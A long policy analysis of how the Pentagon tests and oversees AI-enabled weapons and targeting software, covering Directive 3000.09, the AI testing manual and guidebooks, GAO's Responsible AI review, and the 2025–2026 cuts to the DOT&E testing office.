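The most important part of this record is whether failures decline as the software is updated, which a buyer cannot tell from the total alone. Suppose that two companies each test a boat for 900 hours, updating the software every 300 hours, and each boat stops unexpectedly 19 times. The first boat stops 12 times in the first 300 hours, 5 times in the next 300 and twice in the last 300. The second stops 6, 7 and 6 times. The first company is finding and removing faults, while the second is either failing to correct them or introducing new ones as fast as it removes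 the old.

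## The Pentagon's rules for testing AI weapons

Whether the Pentagon sees such a record depends on which of its rules cover the product. Directives, instructions and manuals bind the department's own staff, but the Pentagon can rewrite or waive them without a vote in Congress. Guidebooks are advice, so a test team can ignore one without breaking a rule.

Two hypothetical products show how differently these documents treat weapons and software. One is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area for up to an hour, uses a camera to look for mobile missile launchers, and dives on one. The other is a decision tool that searches satellite images for buildings used as command posts and sends a ranked list to a targeting officer.

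### Which weapons need senior approval

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires some autonomous weapons to pass two reviews by senior officials, on top of the usual tests. It does not ban autonomous weapons, although people often assume it does.

Under the 2023 directive, the munition's sponsors need approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. No munition exists yet, so these officials judge the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The sponsors need approval again before fielding, when test results are available. For this second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.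 The standard the munition must meet depends on how much harm an unintended attack could do, and the directive sets no figure. Officials could accept weaker evidence for a munition that searches for launchers in an empty desert than for the same munition near a town.

Several kinds of weapon skip both reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, as long as they have no autonomous mode.
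- Autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden or massed attack, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which the 2023 revision added.
- Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

Patriot and Aegis do the kind of defensive work described in the second entry, so a new system much like the Patriot that killed three allied airmen in 2003 could avoid the senior reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive those reviews, but not the legal review, when a military need is urgent.

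Whether the munition counts as autonomous depends on who picks the target. If an operator watches the video and clicks on a launcher, the munition is semi-autonomous, even if its software found the launcher and pointed it out. If the operator only draws a box on a map and the software chooses a launcher inside it, the munition is autonomous. A manufacturer might offer both modes in one aircraft, which would then need the reviews even if crews rarely switched the autonomous mode on. The directive also forbids a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft from choosing its own targets when it loses its radio link. Testers can check this by jamming the link in flight.

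### What the directive asks of testing

A weapon that skips the senior reviews must still go through realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests have to give confidence that it will work against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. For the munition, testers might set out decoy launchers, let a strong wind push the aircraft towards the edge of its box, and place a real launcher just outside the box to see whether it attacks.

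The directive also covers changes made after the first operational tests, and the 2023 text lists machine learning as one cause of such changes. Testers must run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests on the new version, to check that critical safety features have not got worse. They then test any new behaviour separately.

A single overall score would not be enough for this. Suppose the munition's original model recognises 400 of 500 launchers in a set of test pictures and mistakes 2 of 500 coaches for launchers. After retraining, it recognises 450 launchers but mistakes 9 coaches. Its score has risen from 898 to 941 correct answers out of 1,000, but it now mistakes coaches for launchers more than four times as often, which puts the people on them in greater danger. Testers would notice this only if they had decided beforehand that coaches were a safety matter and counted them separately.

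### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known clause requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, American diplomats explained that no fixed level suits every situation and that judgment need not mean manual control. On this reading, a commander who decides where to send a munition, for how long and against what may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody sees the target launcher before the munition hits it.

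The flexibility makes sense because a crew defending a ship may have seconds to decide, while a crew hunting launchers may have an hour. But "appropriate" is too vague for testers to use as a pass-or-fail standard. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested a way to make it more concrete. He argued that people can exercise appropriate judgment only if they understand a system's operating boundaries, which takes rigorous testing and training.

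Testers could measure that understanding by showing commanders a map with 20 vehicles on it, asking which ones the munition would attack, and then flying it over the real vehicles with a dummy warhead. Suppose commanders are right about 19 of the 20 vehicles in desert but only 12 in farmland, where they are close to guessing. That result would support approving the munition for desert use only, whatever its hit rate.

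The Pentagon's technology chief said in May 2026 that the directive needed an update, and in June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered one. A revision could keep the phrase about human judgment and still change a great deal for testers. The clauses that matter most to them are the review of results before fielding, the retesting after software changes and the list of exemptions. If a new text dropped the review before fielding, for example, senior officials would approve the munition based on a test plan and would never have to look at the results. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, the Secretary of Defense must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days.

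### What operational testers must do

Manual 5000.101 of the Department of Defense, in force since 9 December 2024, turns general demands for realistic testing into duties for particular people. It separates four sets of data:

- **Training data**, from which the developer's model learns.
- **Validation data**, drawn from the same population, which the developer uses to tune the model.
- **Test data**, which developers and testers share so that they measure the finished model in the same way.
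- **Independent test data**, which testers withhold from the developer.

The independent set for the munition might include pictures of coaches, decoys and snow-covered launchers, as well as pictures from a damaged camera. It may consist of real data, synthetic data or both, and the test plan must make clear which is which. An entirely synthetic set would be risky if the developer had trained the model on pictures from the same simulator, because the training and test pictures would share the simulator's mistakes.

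Testers must also define how they will judge whether a test was adequate. The manual's examples include measuring how much the test data differs from the training data and how closely it matches the place where troops will use the system. These measures would help with the most common weakness in accuracy claims. If the munition scored 96 per cent on pictures that nearly duplicated its training set, testers would have to report how similar they were, and readers could discount the score.

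Testers need information from the manufacturer for this work, so the Department of Defense makes the programme manager responsible for getting them the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organisations help to draft the contract so that it gives them access to the model and the methods used to train it. It is important to do this early because a company that has already won the contract has little reason to hand over its data for free. Each programme must also have data cards and model cards, which are short documents on where the data came from, what the model is for and where it performs badly. A good model card could help a crew in the same way that a list of the system's known identification errors could have helped the Patriot crews.

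The manual requires testers to evaluate the AI model as part of the complete system, including the people who use it. Testers look at how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds, and whether users can predict what it will do and react when it goes wrong. For the decision tool, they would have to find out whether the targeting officer notices a wrong building on the list, not just score the recognition software.

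The manual sets a weaker requirement for tests of the model by itself, which "may include" tracking bias and instability. Testers must still consider whether a system is "equitable", one of five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, but the manual leaves the specifics to a separate toolkit. A test report could therefore meet the manual's requirements without showing whether the decision tool wrongly flags buildings in one district more often than in another, which someone worried about bias would want to know.

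Testing continues after fielding. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring. Testers must support automatic alerts, a return to an earlier version, and timely detection of data drift (a change in the data the system receives). Suppose the munition normally labels one vehicle in 200 as a launcher, and one week it labels one in 50. The enemy may have moved more launchers into the area or put out decoys, or the first snow may have caused the model to mislabel vehicles. The crew cannot determine the cause from monitoring alone, but the change is a reason to stop relying on last month's test result.

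### Two large gaps in the manual

The manual requires measures such as precision and recall (the share of real targets that a model finds), but each programme sets its own pass thresholds. A single threshold for every system would make little sense, because a false alarm from a missile-warning sensor is a nuisance, while one from the munition can kill people. But a system can pass easily if its programme sets a weak requirement, and testers cannot judge whether it passed if there is no requirement, as in Maven's early years.

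The Department of Defense also excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI from its AI testing rules until methods for testing them mature. Developers used reinforcement learning to train the X-62A's dogfighting programs, and Maven's language model, Claude, is generative AI. The exclusion is partly defensible, because requiring tests that did not work would give false confidence. But it leaves some of the newest military software covered only by the general rules for operational testing, which engineers and officials developed with more predictable systems in mind. The drafters also seem to have applied the exclusion inconsistently, since they listed hallucinations, a typical fault of generative AI, among the problems that a test plan must account for.

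Programmes within the manual's scope can also depart from its procedures. DOT&E reviews and approves any such departure for programmes on its oversight list, so the strength of the rules depends partly on an office that has had to cut its staff since 2025.

### What the guidebooks add

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, released in February 2025, advises government teams who test systems during development. It encourages testers to join a project early, while engineers are still choosing data and can change the design cheaply. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software has a stated property. An engineer might prove that the munition's code never arms the warhead outside the box on the map. Nobody can write a similar proof that the munition recognises launchers, because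 a launcher can't be defined mathematically in terms of camera pixels.

The guidebook also calls for testers to check whether a viable test programme could support each requirement, not just whether the requirement is testable in principle. "The munition shall reliably recognise launchers" is too vague to test. "The munition shall mistake no more than one in 1,000 other vehicles for a launcher" is precise, but by the same arithmetic as for the rare Patriot shootdowns, testers would have to try the munition on about 3,000 varied vehicles, without it mistaking any for a launcher, before they could claim the requirement with 95 per cent confidence. If the budget covers only 300, the Pentagon should be told before it signs the contract.

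The guidebook does not focus on programs that follow rules written by people, as Patriot's did, because it treats them as ordinary software that standard methods can handle. It leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September and covers machines that act physically in the world, such as the munition. Its methods include assurance cases, run-time monitors like the one on the X-62A, and adversarial testing, in which testers play the enemy. The guidebook points out that when nobody controls a machine continuously, much of the responsibility for safety moves from the user to the people who design, build and test it. An operator who has no video link after launching the munition cannot correct its mistakes, so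 testers have to find them before the weapon is used.

They also acknowledge that the Pentagon's models and measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature. The manual still requires operational testers to evaluate that interaction. Two test teams could both comply while measuring different things, which would make their results hard to compare.

### How the decision tool receives less scrutiny

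The four documents cover the two products as follows, assuming that the Pentagon buys both through its acquisition system:

| Document | Force | Munition that picks its own targets | Decision tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding | Applies, with two senior reviews | Does not apply |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding | Applies, except to reinforcement learning and generative AI | Applies, with the same exceptions |
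| February 2025 guidebook | Advice | Applies | Applies |
| September 2025 guidebook | Advice | Applies | Does not apply |

The directive does not cover the decision tool because it is not a weapon system. No under secretary has to approve the tool before development or review its results before officers start using it. The September guidebook is about robots, so it reasonably leaves out "human decision aids that do not physically act", but the Pentagon has not published an equivalent guidebook for targeting software. That leaves the manual as the main binding document on AI testing that covers the tool. The manual applies only in part if the developer adds a language model that explains in plain English why a building is on the list, and it may not apply at all if the tool is introduced as an upgrade or an experiment.

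The potential harm does not justify such a large difference. Suppose a force launches 200 munitions in a campaign and 5 per cent hit the wrong vehicle, resulting in 10 wrong strikes. In the same campaign, the decision tool lists 5,000 buildings and is also wrong 5 per cent of the time, resulting in 250 wrong entries. If the force intends to strike every building that survives review, its officers must catch 240 of the 250 errors, or 96 per cent, to keep wrong strikes to 10.

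Practical arguments support treating the two differently. An officer can reject a building the software lists, but nobody can recall a munition in its final dive. Reviewing every program that helps an analyst would also leave senior officials little time for anything else. The Pentagon could limit the extra reviews to tools that nominate targets for attack, not those that sort reports or plan fuel deliveries. This rule would cover the command-post finder in its original form, as well as a general search program once officers began using it to choose targets.

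### What ten projects told the auditors

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined whether project teams follow the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy. The policy is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, partly so that troops adopt them faster. It is based on the 2020 ethical principles and on six tenets that the deputy secretary of defense set out in a May 2021 memo.

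The tenets are closer to advice than to rules. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, they stress oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, described the document as "a memo" rather than a department instruction. The ethical principles have more force for programmes covered by the manual, because it requires them to document how they comply.

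GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the study, lists them as the five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects were a mixture of weapons technology and decision tools. According to AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian news report on the study, they included:

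- sensors that would let the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle detect and track enemy drones
- target recognition for the Navy's uncrewed vessels
- software that lets drones from different manufacturers operate together
- AI agents that help Marine Corps battalions make decisions when they have lost contact with headquarters
- a Cyber Command system of agents built around a large language model.

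The Cyber Command system appears to fall outside Manual 5000.101 because it uses generative AI, and the Marine Corps agents may do so too.

The main answers, as reported in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), were:

| Question about the project | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
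| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after fielding? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has guidance set up an oversight body, or begun to? | 9 yes |
| Has guidance set up oversight activities, or begun to? | 7 yes |

Every AI system used in combat has risks, and a team that has identified some has at least looked for them. The four offices that had identified none are arguably more worrying, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked. Czyz confirmed that some projects were at an early stage, which may also explain some of the uncertainty about monitoring. Deciding early how to monitor a system is still cheaper, because engineers can easily build one that records its inputs and outputs, while adding a recorder to a fielded vehicle may mean new hardware and another round of tests.

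Requirements matter more than the word "aligned" suggests. If the requirements for a target recogniser don't mention monitoring or limits on errors, the contractor has no duty to provide them and testers have no criterion to apply. As a result, a team that believes in all six tenets could still buy a system that meets none of them.

### How far the answers can be generalised

The ten projects are a small part of the total. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and they thought the real number was probably higher. If GAO had drawn the ten at random and the teams on three did not know about monitoring, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all projects in that position would run from about 7 to 65 per cent, or about 25 to 247 of the 378. Even this range is too precise, since GAO cautions that the answers cannot show how common its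 findings are across the department.

A few cases can still disprove a general assurance. An official who told Congress that every AI project had a monitoring plan would have to explain why three teams did not know of one. Individual cases can also show why a rule fails in practice. Bot Mutiny cites a Marine Corps response that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the work on weapons takes place. It also cites an Air Force response that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. The manual tells programme managers to secure access to this information, so either the manual did not cover the project or the contract did not deliver what testers needed.

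The survey is also a year old. It ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, EconoTimes reports, although GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026. Officials answered about six months after the manual took effect, before the autonomy guidebook appeared and before the January 2026 AI strategy put more emphasis on speed. They were also describing their own projects, so an auditor would have to ask a team for recent records to check whether monitoring worked.

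### Who is supposed to help the project teams

Much of the guidance depends on the Responsible AI Division, a small office under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who has overall responsibility for the Pentagon's use of AI. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In August 2025 the Pentagon had changed the chief officer's reporting line from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering.

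By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained incomplete, according to Military Times, though the count does not show how important those tasks were. Three people can hardly advise 378 projects in any depth. Even if they did nothing else and gave every project equal time, each person would have 126 projects and about two working days a year per project.

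A working council was meant to let different parts of the Pentagon share solutions. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. GAO's survey took place almost entirely within this gap, so the answers may reflect a period when teams had unusually little help. The council has met again since, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

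GAO recommended that the Pentagon write such a charter and address the division's need for staff. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. KJZZ reported that neither change had happened by 22 October, only eight days after publication. The recommendations are sensible but modest, because the Pentagon could carry out both in full without any of the ten teams adding a requirement, a test or a monitoring plan.

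### What Congress has required

GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on two older recommendations. These were to define which organisations are responsible for working together on AI and to assign someone to identify the AI workforce, with a deadline, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Representative Don Bacon had complained at a May 2025 hearing that it was often unclear who in the Pentagon was responsible for what. In September 2026, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were increasingly concerned about officials putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

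The Pentagon already has some legal duties. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires it to report regularly to Congress until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The reports would cover the loitering munition but not the decision tool. The framework could cover both, because it concerns models rather than weapons. It could give targeting software some of the scrutiny that Directive 3000.09 reserves for weapons.

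## Faster fielding and the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Rules for testing AI do little unless someone outside a programme checks that its team follows them. In the United States, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, does much of this checking. It also decides whether programmes on its oversight list may depart from the Pentagon's AI testing manual. The Secretary of Defense cut most of DOT&E's civilian posts in May 2025. In 2026 the Pentagon closed public access to the office's annual reports and pressed for faster approval of AI models and counter-drone systems.

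### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

American troops in Vietnam received M16 rifles that were known to jam. Testing had not resolved the problem in the rush to get the rifles to the troops, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cited the M16 and the test failures of an Army anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, in an August 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

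A programme manager wants the programme to succeed and may be able to choose which results to report. Suppose a missile must hit 80 per cent of the time but hits only 60 per cent. It has about a 17 per cent chance of scoring eight or more hits in a set of ten shots by luck. If the programme fires five sets and reports only the best, it has about a 60 per cent chance of appearing to pass. An outsider can prevent this by setting the test plan before the first shot and seeing the results of all five sets afterwards.

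The U.S. Code gives DOT&E's director the power to do both. The director approves test plans and may see any Pentagon record the work requires, send observers to any operational test, and take findings straight to the Secretary without anyone's agreement. The director is a Senate-confirmed civilian, independent of the officials who buy weapons. The services' own operational testers have less freedom. They ultimately answer to a service that wants its weapon fielded, as Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Responsible Statecraft.

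The director can delay a major weapon but cannot shut down a programme, as officials quoted in a CNN story carried by KTVZ pointed out. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* says full production needs the office's sign-off. This overstates the office's power, because an unfavourable report also meets the legal requirement. The office's influence depends on finding faults and reporting them to people who can act on them.

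### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that he considered redundant or that no law required. He limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. He also ended its contractor support within seven days.

Reports give different sizes for the cut because they start from different staff counts. The office had 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). CBS News counted 118 civilian employees. Going down to 30 is a cut of 76 per cent from 126, 72 per cent from 106 and 75 per cent from 118. A defence official told reporters at the time that the cut was "more than 50%", which was true but understated it.

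Some posts later came back. In its report of 30 June 2026, GAO listed the authorised civilian positions by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
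| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May 2025 column adds up to 89 rather than 126, perhaps because it leaves out directorates that the reorganisation abolished. Military Times (2026) reports that the office eliminated two directorates, one covering networks, space and missile defence and the other covering strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Cyber has recovered almost all its posts, while land warfare has about a quarter of its former posts.

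The office was also weakened by the loss of its senior deputy directors, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals when dealing with the services. Action officers, the more junior staff who assess individual programmes, took on the deputies' jobs as well as their own. They told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and named electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise. A tester without that background might accept a test plan that includes jamming a drone's radio link but not feeding it a false position.

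The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, supplied analysts and kept the central store of test data. Because of the contractor cut, action officers lost access to that store for about two months, according to the lawmakers' letter. GAO also found that they had less office space secure enough for classified work.

### Fewer programmes under independent review

DOT&E had between 237 and 266 programmes on its oversight list from fiscal year 2021 to 2024. GAO counted 265 in 2024 and 173 in 2025, a fall of 35 per cent. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports a fall from 251 to 152. The office issues new lists at irregular intervals, so the two counts probably come from lists with different dates. Breaking Defense reported that the office started with 173 programmes and then removed 90, but in GAO's table 173 is the number after the reduction.

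Not every removal meant a loss of scrutiny. Some programmes had finished testing, others had been cancelled or merged, and DOT&E decided it no longer needed to oversee some of the rest. Those decisions deserve the most attention, because an understaffed office has a reason to find oversight unnecessary. The changes also affected the XM7, the Army's new rifle. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that the new list marks it for live-fire oversight only. The Army can still run its own operational tests, but DOT&E, which Congress created partly because of a faulty rifle, no longer oversees them.

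The staff shrank faster than the list of programmes, so the workload per person grew. In May 2025 there was about one authorised civilian post for every two programmes on the 2024 list, compared with one for nearly four programmes on the shorter list in January 2026. These ratios are rough because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff.

DOT&E's oversight is thinnest for rapid programmes. The middle tier of acquisition is a route for prototyping and fielding new equipment without many of the usual steps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Action officers worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The U.S. Code has long let the director designate other programmes as major ones, which subjects them to the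 same rules on test plans and reports as other major programmes. The director could therefore extend oversight to a rapid programme for new targeting software, but would need staff to carry it out. GAO suggested that Congress consider naming rapid programmes in the law, which would leave less to the director's discretion.

### A risk without a confirmed case

GAO reported a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls in how well they work or survive, but it did not report a confirmed case of this. Its staffing figures and programme counts are solid evidence that the office can do less. The claim about risk comes largely from action officers, who have an interest in keeping their office large but are also best placed to know which test plans they no longer have time to read.

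The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm. GAO finished its work about a year after the cuts, and many faults appear only after years of use. A smaller testing office also finds fewer faults, so the record can look better even though the weapons are no safer. Suppose 20 programmes each have a serious defect. An office that examines them all closely enough to catch three-quarters of the defects would document 15, while one that can examine only eight programmes that closely would document six.

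Congress directed DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but Military Times found that the office had not done so by May 2026. A December 2025 amendment to the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon has nevertheless proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. DOT&E was still analysing its workload in June 2026, so the Pentagon proposed the cut without the study that could show whether the smaller budget was enough.

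### The withdrawn annual reports

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. The reports describe what testers did with each major weapon and what went wrong. The 2005 entry on Patriot, for example, described flight tests against only one or two targets at a time. The office now directs readers to a site that requires a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to military personnel, officials and some contractors.

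The Pentagon's explanation was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". This is plausible, because a language model can compare thousands of pages much faster than an analyst. But foreign intelligence services have had years to copy the old reports, and POGO has put copies online. POGO also found on 17 August that anyone who knew the files' web addresses could still open many of them. Withholding future reports might protect some secrets, but an official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether the Pentagon plans to do this.

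Critics argue that the removal is illegal. Warren and Norcross cite the law on DOT&E, which requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of each annual report with no restrictions on distribution. That clause does not mention a website. A second statute, quoted by POGO, provides a stronger argument because it requires the Pentagon to post its legally required reports to Congress on a public website. Together the two laws seem to require publication, and they already let the director put sensitive details in a classified version.

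The Pentagon has restricted the reports before. It took them off its website after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the public could still get printed copies, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Tom Christie, who ran DOT&E at the time, described the reasoning as "why advertise that our weapons don't work", but he later favoured putting the reports back online. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021) describes a plan to issue a restricted report alongside a public one. A year later, Congress added the requirement for a version without distribution controls.

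Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and answer their questions by 26 August. That month, Military Times found that readers still needed an access card, and there is no sign that the Pentagon has restored the links since.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

In a memo on AI dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the armed forces to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and the security approvals software needs to run on military networks.

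The memo sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly under the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. The law requires operational testing of major weapons and the director's approval of their test plans, so the board cannot waive either. But most rules written specifically for AI are Pentagon policy, so the board could apparently excuse a targeting tool from the manual's requirement for test data that the developer has never seen. Hegseth did not explain how this power fits with DOT&E's right to approve departures from the manual.

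By law, DOT&E's annual report must assess waivers of testing requirements, any concerns they raise and what officials are doing to address those concerns. Closing the reports to the public matters more now that a board exists to grant waivers, because outsiders could otherwise use the reports to see whether the board had waived a paperwork requirement or a safety test.

Hegseth also ordered the chief digital and AI officer to agree with AI companies on a delivery schedule that "enables" the Pentagon to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. This is to be a primary criterion when the Pentagon buys models. The target need not reduce safety, since commanders don't have to switch on the thirtieth day and an older model may be worse than its replacement. But 30 days may be too short for some tests. Suppose testers can run a stored set of 5,000 questions in two days but need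 six weeks to watch staff use the new model in exercises. They could release the model for office work within 30 days and keep the old version for targeting until the exercises end, but the memo does not separate those uses.

The strategy measures progress by how quickly systems are deployed, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Officials could define mission effect to include errors, but the other two measures could reward the wrong behaviour. For example, officers who approve a tool's suggestions without checking them will use it more often than officers who stop to investigate.

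### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth extended this approach to counter-drone systems, such as jammers and interceptors, in a memo he signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov describes several instructions that affect testing:

- If another service or federal agency has already cleared a system or a use of it, officials must use that evidence, including test results, to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat.
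- If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant an interim or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues.
- Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.

JIATF-401, a joint task force for counter-drone work, will coordinate the safety reviews. It will also keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). This could make evidence easier to find. The task force had already adopted standard testing guidelines in March, which should help one service use another's results.

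The memo also requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to the task force, and a request left unanswered for 30 days goes to the Secretary's office. ExecutiveGov mentions no matching duty to explain an approval. If there is none, an official with doubtful test results would find it easier to approve a request than to reject it. Requiring a short signed reason for either decision would take little time.

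### Duplication, savings and delay

Hegseth argued that the old DOT&E duplicated other people's work, cost too much and slowed the delivery of weapons. Each claim has some support. The services already have operational test agencies, and DOT&E mostly oversees and re-examines their tests. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

A second analysis of the same shots can expose a bad choice by the first team, such as leaving out the shots on which the jammer worked, though it is duplication in the sense that it produces no new data. It is most useful when the second team doesn't answer to the same commander. Duplicate reviews within one service would be a better place to look for savings.

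Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year. CBS News reports that the office cost about $377 million a year and was evaluating over 230 systems, or roughly $1.6 million per system. The savings are about 0.02 per cent of the Pentagon's proposed $1.5 trillion budget for 2027. If the lost oversight let through one fault every ten years that cost $3 billion to fix, it would roughly cancel them out. Nobody can say how likely that is, but the Pentagon has published no analysis to support its savings estimate, and Warren and Norcross were still asking for one 15 months after the memo.

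The Pentagon's best argument for the cuts is that testing delays fielding. Hegseth said in November 2025 that he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", which is reasonable if the acquisition risk is only wasted money. A base under drone attack needs a defence quickly, but a jammer that fails against a common type of drone also adds to operational risk. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that former senior officials thought the cuts could speed up fielding but would remove critical independent oversight. Responsible Statecraft cites independent assessments that found the office's testing did not cause undue delay.

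The Pentagon had other ways to save time. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers in programmes earlier, testing in short repeated rounds and using more digital twins, detailed computer models of a particular system. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to Warren and Norcross.

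Some of the critics' claims also go too far. Grazier told Responsible Statecraft that hiding the reports is "proof positive" that American weapons are "garbage", but officials may hide a report for many reasons. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, said in the same article that the reports had already lost most of their critical content. If he is right, restoring the office to its early 2025 size would not fully restore its value. Concern about the cuts is bipartisan. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said they would effectively reverse congressional policy.

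### Which measures remove repetition and which remove evidence

A test is repetition if people can already predict its result from earlier ones. By that standard, the measures have quite different effects:

| Measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Using another service's test results | Removes repetition if the version, use and surroundings match |
| Ending oversight of programmes that have finished testing | Removes repetition until the design changes |
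| Limiting legal reviews to ten days | Removes waiting if the lawyers already have adequate test results |
| Granting interim approvals | Postpones evidence, and loses it if nobody finishes the tests |
| Cutting action officers and leaving most rapid programmes off the list | Removes independent evidence |
| Waiving the AI manual's test requirements | Removes evidence unless another test answers the same question |
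| Closing the annual reports | Keeps the evidence but hides it from the public |

Matching the test surroundings to those where a system will be used can be hard. Suppose an AI program that tells drones from birds mistakes 1 per cent of birds for drones. An inland base where 20 birds fly past each hour would get one false alarm every five hours. A coastal base with 500 birds an hour would get five every hour, even if the program is no worse at recognising gulls, and crews there might start ignoring the alarms. The coastal base needs to test the program around gulls for a few days, but it can do so without repeating the whole inland test.

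Sharing results can free up time for such local tests. Suppose four services each plan 100 trials of the same system in similar desert conditions. Together they would run 400 trials and learn about only one setting. If they instead shared one set of 100 desert trials and each added 50 at its own kind of base, they would learn about five settings from 300 trials.

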